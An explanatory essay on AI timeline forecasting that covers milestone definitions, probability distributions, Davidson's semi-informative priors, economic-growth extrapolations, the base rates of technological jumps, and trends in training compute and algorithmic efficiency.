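# Forecasting transformative AI from base rates and trends, and the case for preparing for short timelines

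## What the forecasts are about and how they are stated

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach certain levels of ability, especially the level at which they could do most of the cognitive work that people now do. These estimates are called AI timelines. Some forecasters start from the history of earlier technologies, others from measurements of how fast AI's computing power and skills are growing, and many also look at expert surveys and prediction markets. Governments, companies and individuals use the forecasts to judge how urgently they need to prepare. Two forecasts that give different years may still agree, because they may refer to different events or report different statistics from the same probability distribution.

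### The milestones

The best-known target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, much as OpenAI's founding charter does. Expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which has meant either machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human or machines that outperform humans at every task.

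In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, mostly replaced the term "AGI" with narrower milestones, each with its own test.

An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company, if it had to choose, would dismiss its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, an AC running on 5% of the company's computing power would do as much coding as all of today's human coders working without AI.

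A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) meets the same kind of test for research as a whole. The company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. Unlike an AC, a SAR must have "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. A system qualifies if, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. When the group's members do say AGI, they usually mean TED-AI. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between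 the best humans and the median professional.

Transformative AI, unlike the targets above, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An AI system could pass every test above inside one company's data centre and still not transform society for years. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to have large social effects. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

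The date a forecaster gives depends on the milestone. At the end of December 2025, Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, gave a median of mid-2032 for AC. In January 2026, the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave his median for TED-AI as January 2035. The two medians are two and a half years apart, although he gave them within a few weeks of each other and used the same model. Wording can make a much larger difference. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

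Definitions also change while the term stays the same. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the group's earlier work, defined a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as one that could do the job of the best human researcher "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". Under the current definition, an SAR only has to match a team of the best researchers, so old and new SAR dates refer to different milestones.

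Forecasters disagree about how much time separates the milestones. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses "timelines" for the time until AC or SAR and "takeoff" for the time from SAR to superintelligence and beyond. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI that does AI research will improve itself rapidly, which they call an intelligence explosion, so they expect superintelligence soon after SAR. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that many people with long timelines reject this link between SAR and rapid progress to superintelligence. They think a superb AI researcher would still have to wait for data from fields outside AI research, and evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not settle whether they are right.

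### Timelines as distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance of the milestone arriving by each date. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. This distribution is right-skewed, with five years between the first two dates and more than fifty between the last two. Such forecasts naturally have this shape because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be late by any amount.

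In a right-skewed distribution the most likely year, the median and the mean come apart. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that a forecaster allows only seven possible years:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2075 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027 (tied with 2035 only because the example lumps later years together), but the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2030. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2037. Moving the last 10% from 2075 to 2175 would raise the mean by ten years without changing the median. A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean, which is a good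 reason to quote medians.

The best-known case of confusion over this is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took the title for a prediction that this would happen in that year. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, had already written at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing and that other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the likeliest years or close to it.

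The mix-up can distort how much a forecast seems to have changed. By November 2025 Kokotajlo's median was around 2030. Comparing that with the 2027 in the title makes the forecast seem to have slipped by three years, when the median had moved by two. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made this kind of comparison. Some had used another number that is easy to mistake for a median, the date a model produces when every input is set to its median value. Modellers get the true median by running the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and taking the middle result, and the two dates can differ considerably.

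### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many current forecasts are conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates were for the real world or for a world in which nobody holds AI back, and that its own forecasters had made different assumptions about this. Since then its forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its November forecast, predicts that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

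The condition can matter a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule that date out. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Quoting the 60% without the condition makes SAR by that date seem more likely than not, when the forecaster thinks it is less likely than not. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because a missed date doesn't count against the forecaster if a slowdown occurs.

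### Doubling times and effective compute

Most trends in this field are roughly exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Forecasters usually state the speed as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows from *a* to *b* in *d* × log₂(*b*/*a*) months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate a trend to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. The trend is in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC around May 2028. The same forecasters also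 derived a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, which would put AC in late 2027. All three inputs are partly guesswork.

Some forecasters think certain trends are superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 25 months. No real quantity does that, so a superexponential trend has to slow down eventually, but before it does, it can reach a given level much sooner than an exponential trend would.

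Forecasters track training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, more closely than any other input. They count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Because the numbers are huge, they compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as much, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. In its scenario, a fictional company's first big model takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4.

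Raw compute understates progress because researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less of it. Forecasters call this gain algorithmic efficiency and multiply it by training compute to get effective compute. If methods have become ten times as efficient since some reference year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today is equivalent to one of 10²⁷ FLOP using that year's methods. The two sources of growth add when measured in orders of magnitude, so two orders of magnitude from hardware and one from algorithms increase effective compute by three.

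Effective compute is ambiguous until someone picks a measure of performance, because efficiency may have grown faster on one measure than on another. The AI Futures Project concedes this, and adds that treating training compute as the one number that determines an AI model's ability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now defaults to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The underlying forecasting model still converts between effective compute and the index, at a constant number of points per order of magnitude.

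### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster who takes the outside view sets aside most of what is special about AI and asks how often comparable things have happened. The comparable cases form a reference class, and the frequency within it is the base rate. For example, a forecaster might ask what share of the technologies that researchers seriously pursued arrived within twenty years. The estimate depends on which cases count as comparable. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value for something with no precedent.

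The inside view bases a forecast on specific facts about AI. Its simplest form is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured growth rate will continue or change in some stated way. A causal model also represents what drives the trend, so it can predict slower growth if chips run short and faster growth if AI helps with AI research. Models of this kind can use far more evidence than a base rate can, but they can also go wrong in many more ways.

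In practice people mix the two. Kokotajlo thinks detailed models are only worth using after asking simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts believe in it. The AI Futures Project also borrows a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which applies a base rate to trends. The group's first model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC. Lifland instead said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and at the end of 2025 still thought the later date looked better.

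This kind of caution can also fail. In 2021 Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because Lifland reasoned that people who go into AI safety tend to be the ones who expect AI soon. A year later the median had moved to 2050, after AI progressed much faster on two benchmarks than Lifland and other forecasters had expected.

### What counts as short and long

Around 2020, "short" timelines meant ten or fifteen years and "long" ones meant late in the century or beyond. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2070, and Kokotajlo was unusual in giving even odds, in November 2020, that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. In late 2026, "short" means a year or two. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a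 SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. A median in the early 2030s is now near the middle of the range. Multiplier, for example, attributes a median of March 2031 for full automation of AI research to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. "Long" can mean several decades, a view that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* associates with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize.

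## Base rates from past technologies and past growth

A forecaster can put a probability on AGI while knowing almost nothing about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that no one has built AGI yet. Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

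### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and started by assuming that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after *N* sunrises is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

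For AGI the trials are years of research, and so far every one has failed. A run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so by Bayes' theorem each value of *p* now gets a weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of *p* under those weights:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if the forecaster had seen two imaginary trials before the real ones, one success and one failure, and then counted successes.

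The chance of going several years without AGI is the product of the chances for each year. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 years without it since 1956. The chance that 2027 also passes without AGI is then 71/72. If it does, the chance for 2028 is 72/73, and so on up to 90/91 for 2046. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the product is 71/91. The chance of AGI by the end of 2046 is therefore 20/91, or about 22%.

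By the same arithmetic, the chance reaches 50% after another 71 years. Under Laplace's rule, a process always has about a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has, and the AI Futures Project applies the same rule of thumb to trends. Davidson distrusts this rule. For example, a building that has stood for one month will probably stand for much more than another month, because most buildings do.

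The 22% figure is unreliable for the same reason. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

### Semi-informative priors

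Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying, with a more sensible value. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance of success is 1/(*N* + *n*) in the next year and *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1) within the next *m* years. Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. With Davidson's preferred value of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the 20 years after 2026 is 20/389, or about 5%.

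These formulas assume one imaginary success, or "virtual success". Using fewer makes the forecaster lose hope faster as failures mount. Davidson thinks anything from a half to one is reasonable, and within that range the results change little. The first-trial probability matters far more:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort | Chance in the 20 years after 70 failed ones |
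|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 2% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.6% |

Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with several reference classes. He finds the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successful cases, which took a median of 75 years. But the list leaves out failed projects, and AGI may be unusually hard, so he lowers the chance of success within a century to a conservative 25%, which corresponds to 1/300. The data on mathematical conjectures are better, and mathematicians resolve about one open conjecture in 170 each year, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI. A third class, technologies that transformed work and society, suggests a value below 1/130, assuming history contains two of them. Davidson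 calls all these arguments weak and would not object to a figure three times higher or lower.

In this framework, 70 years of failure don't count heavily against AGI coming soon, though a sceptic might say they should. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those years reduce the annual chance only to 1/370, because someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from its first 70 years. To get a very low probability, a forecaster must have thought AGI would be extremely hard before anyone tried to build it.

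The start date matters less than one might expect, for the same reason. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2% if the search began in 1956 and 4.8% if it began in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. One could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. That gives 0.2% if every year counts equally, but about 3% if ancient years count for less because technology advanced more slowly.

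### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year should perhaps count for more if the field grows a lot during it. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He assumes that this total grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Each calendar year then counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated from 2020, rises from 4% to 8%.

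Counting compute can raise the estimate further. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run to date. To compare these trials with ordinary years, Davidson estimates how much growth in compute is equivalent to a doubling of research. Over seven years in which AI researcher-years roughly doubled, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute. He rounds this to five doublings of compute for one doubling of research. In an ordinary field, research grows by 0.06 doublings a year, so 0.3 doublings of compute count as one ordinary year.

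Davidson starts the count with one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. Compute doubled about 59 times between then and GPT-3 in 2020, which counts as 193 ordinary years of failure. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion and compute becomes a hundred times cheaper, there will be another 21 doublings, which count as 69 ordinary years. The chance of success is then 69/(300 + 193 + 69 − 1), about 12%, close to the 13% in Davidson's own table. If spending reaches only $100 million, the chance is 7%. The method is very sensitive to how fast compute grows. The roughly 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone counts as 20 ordinary years.

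Davidson's central figure for compute is higher still, at 15%, because he averages in some estimates based on the human brain and on evolution. His final forecast gives equal initial weight to years, researchers and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

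A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to Davidson's method, objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" of building AGI was, let alone how likely it was to succeed, so the result is "useless". The objection has less force than it seems to, because Davidson doesn't estimate the first trial directly. He asks how likely success should have looked over 50 or 100 years and works backwards, so the result hardly depends on how finely he divides that period into trials. He also tried models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, which makes early success nearly impossible. After a few decades, these models agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two, provided the forecaster had no idea how many steps were left.

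### Accelerations in economic growth

AGI might also belong in the same class as past events that made the whole economy grow faster. Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that growth has sped up enormously over history, so even someone who trusts no theory of growth should give some probability to it speeding up again.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tries to estimate the size and timing of the next acceleration in economic growth. He describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that mode is fully established. Each new mode was about 150 to 250 times as fast as the last. If the next one is faster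 by a similar factor, the economy will double every one to two weeks. Hanson suggests that computers might cause this by replacing most human labour.

Hanson's dates are much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900. The estimated speed of industrial growth barely changed, but the date when industry would come to dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060. The refitted model also predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. In a later abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

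Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits one continuous curve to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The simplest form of the equation is d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*¹⁺ᵇ, where *Y* is output and *b* is positive. Its solution is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*)^(1/*b*), so output becomes infinite at a finite date *T*. On the fitted curve, output is $500 trillion ten years before *T*. It grows about 60-fold by one year before *T*, and about 60-fold again by a tenth of a year before *T*. Roodman adds random shocks to the equation and gets a median of 2047 for *T*, give or take 16 years.

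Runaway growth follows from fairly standard economics once people can invest in technology as well as in labour and machines. Suppose an economy doubles all its ordinary inputs and also doubles the output it gets from each unit of input. Output rises from 1 to 4. The next round of investment is four times as large, enough to triple both, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects, about models in which AI replaces labour, that the result depends on how strongly returns diminish. Output goes to infinity if a key exponent is slightly above 1, but growth eventually settles down if it is slightly below.

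Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the model breaks down and that something it omits will become decisive, such as the time people need to adopt inventions or the depletion of natural resources. The year is therefore not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to another growth explosion, but one of his simulations ends in collapse. Growth was also faster in the nineteenth century than the model would predict from earlier history, and it has been slower than predicted since 1990. Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, that the record could reflect either continuous acceleration or a series of separate growth modes. There have been too few transitions for the data to show which is right.

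An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968.

### How often technologies jump

AGI could also arrive through a sudden leap that no trend predicted. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, measures how often such leaps have happened in past technologies. It expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

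*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events, across 38 trends, that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. The power of explosives for their weight rose about fourfold over roughly a thousand years, then more than two-thousandfold with the first nuclear weapons. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had been improving steadily for years, but they set no transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross the ocean.

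Such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies about a 2% chance of one in a given trend over 20 years. That is probably too high for a typical technology, because the group picked trends that it suspected of jumping. But large jumps accounted for 14% of the progress it measured, so they matter more than their frequency suggests. The two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, though the image-recognition record was very short. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) finds no compelling reason to think a large jump in AI is more likely than the "extremely low base rate".

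This base rate is evidence against AGI arriving suddenly and far ahead of trend, but we can infer little from it about whether AGI will arrive on trend or whether the trend will speed up. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump of some size. Grace tentatively infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely.

### How much the base rates can tell

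All these forecasts depend mostly on the choice of reference class. With the same 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next 20 years can be 22% or 0.6%, depending on what the forecaster thinks AGI resembles. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter complained that people can get any conclusion they want from history by choosing the right technology. Davidson addresses this problem by using many reference classes and not relying too heavily on any of them. That makes cherry-picking harder, but he still had to weigh them by intuition. He also has not tested the method against history. He suggests checking how well it would have predicted the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important, but leaves that for future work.

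The bigger problem is that the method ignores evidence of how close AI is getting to AGI. It counts the years that produced GPT-3, GPT-4 and later systems only as more years without AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were plainly far from AGI. By 2026 the same omission makes them too low. Josh Thorsteinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open mathematical problem that would have taken an expert an estimated one to three months.

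Davidson offers the number only as a starting point, to adjust in light of other evidence. At 5%, the odds against AGI within 20 years are about 18 to 1, so a forecaster needs evidence about 18 times as likely if AGI is coming in that period as if it isn't to reach even odds. Starting from Laplace's 22%, evidence three and a half times as likely is enough. The prior therefore matters, but someone who considers recent progress very strong evidence can start from Davidson's low figure and still end up with short timelines.

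### Which forecast is the cautious one

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), the essay Thorsteinson was commenting on, Stefan Schubert says he thinks a low base rate is no longer the cautious choice. He starts from the sceptics' own standard, that people should prefer clear empirical trends to hunches and long chains of argument. Ten years ago that standard counted against short timelines, which rested on intuition or on loose analogies with the brain. Now there are measurements of what AI can do and, most importantly, of the revenue it earns. Schubert thinks it unreasonable to assume that people who pay for AI and use it every day are wrong about its value. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and he puts the burden of proof on those who expect that. He accepts that technical obstacles or politics could break the trend, but denies that predicting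 a break is "conservative".

Yarrow Bouchard, the most persistent critic in the replies, objects that a trend is no evidence about the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will last. Bouchard argues that nobody expects an accelerating car to eventually pass the speed of light, because people know how cars work, and that investors can't pick shares by extending last year's price charts. Bouchard adds that AI revenue would look much the same so far if AI were a bubble, or a set of useful but narrow products. Craig Green makes a milder version of the last point, that today's systems could drive a great deal of economic growth even if progress towards AGI stalled.

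Another commenter, JoshYou, shows that base rates can also fail for revenue growth. In late 2025, an analyst projecting OpenAI's revenue could find no software company that had grown so fast at that size, so the analyst used data from much smaller firms, whose growth rates drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Anthropic's growth instead sped up as its revenue rose, from about 800% in 2025 to a tripling in a single quarter of 2026. JoshYou doesn't expect that pace to last or think it proves that transformative AI is close, but does find it strongly suggestive.

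Schubert and Bouchard partly mean different things by caution. Extending a trend assumes a constant growth rate and may imply a world transformed within a few years. A low base rate implies a familiar world, but if the trend would otherwise lead to AGI, it also implies that growth will slow before then. Schubert is right that a forecast from a low base rate needs a reason as much as one from a trend. Bouchard's objection gets stronger the further ahead one extrapolates. One more doubling of revenue or ability needs little explanation, but ten more require enough chips, power, money and ideas to sustain the growth. Von Foerster's population curve fitted nearly two thousand years of data and still failed within a decade, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer.

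## Trends in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

AI developers improve their models by using more compute, better training methods, and more or better data. Forecasters extrapolate all three, but they can measure some much better than others. Estimates of annual growth range from fourfold to sixfold for training compute and from 1.6-fold to 60-fold for algorithmic efficiency. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware.

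### Compute

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use to train a model, so outsiders estimate it, either by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time or by working from the size of the model and its training data. A standard formula for language models is *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

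Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November. The 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 25 times as much as GPT-4. The latest part of the trend is the least certain because developers have revealed little since early 2025.

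The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which matches the annual growth in compute. Epoch AI also finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. Longer runs cost more, so the 3.5-fold growth in cost already includes this. The rest of that growth, about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4), comes from training on more expensive sets of chips.

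Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. Chips and methods improve during a run, so beyond a certain length a developer does better to wait and start with the improved ones. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027 (90% range: 2025 to 2029). Without another source of growth to replace longer runs, training compute would then grow about 3.7-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference with more chips, but they would have to build bigger data centres sooner.

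Chip performance per dollar has the longest record. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that it has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over shorter periods, the growth is uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat for a period ending in mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

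The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to compare how much compute successive models needed to reach the same level of performance. If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and another got the same score with 10²⁴ in 2025, efficiency grew tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. But few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year.

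The other method is to fit a statistical model in which performance depends on compute and release date, and then calculate how much extra compute would have had the same effect as a release one year later. This uses more of the data, but it usually relies on the false assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Ho reports a critic's argument that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than one of Ho's own papers estimated.

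The best-known estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. It covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, puts many benchmarks on one scale and gives a main estimate of about sixfold a year. That estimate includes some gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The two estimates may not conflict, since the uncertainty range is 1.5 to 64 for the first and 2 to 50 across model families for the second. But a forecaster has to choose a number, and over five years threefold annual growth gives a factor of 243, while sixfold gives nearly 7,800.

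The second paper also tried the simple method and got a median estimate of tenfold a year. Individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Ho's own guess for all training is now tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

Higher estimates of algorithmic progress often measure efficiency gains in matching a capability that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates these gains at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. This method does not help the leading company get further ahead, so catch-up rates are a poor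 guide to when the first AGI will arrive.

Falling prices seem to offer independent support for the threefold figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this agrees closely with the pre-training estimate and with a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement may be partly luck, though, because prices reflect the cost of running models and the pre-training estimate concerns the cost of training them.

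### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the gains. The 2024 paper had implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, the main earlier design, improved it 7.9-fold at small scale. Generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

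They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. This happens whenever a new design has a steeper scaling curve. Suppose the old design's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−α) and the new one's in proportion to *C*^(−β), with β larger than α. To match the new design at compute *C*, the old one needs compute proportional to *C*^(β/α). The efficiency gain is therefore proportional to *C*^(β/α − 1), which keeps rising as companies use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

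At 2023 training budgets of about 10²² FLOP, the switch to Transformers accounts for an extrapolated 352-fold gain in efficiency. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes another factor of 3.7. The gains from both changes grow with scale. The remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

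The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. If companies keep training the same modern kind of Transformer, a mixture of experts, on ever more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who compares against the LSTM could correctly measure rapid algorithmic progress even though the methods in use haven't changed.

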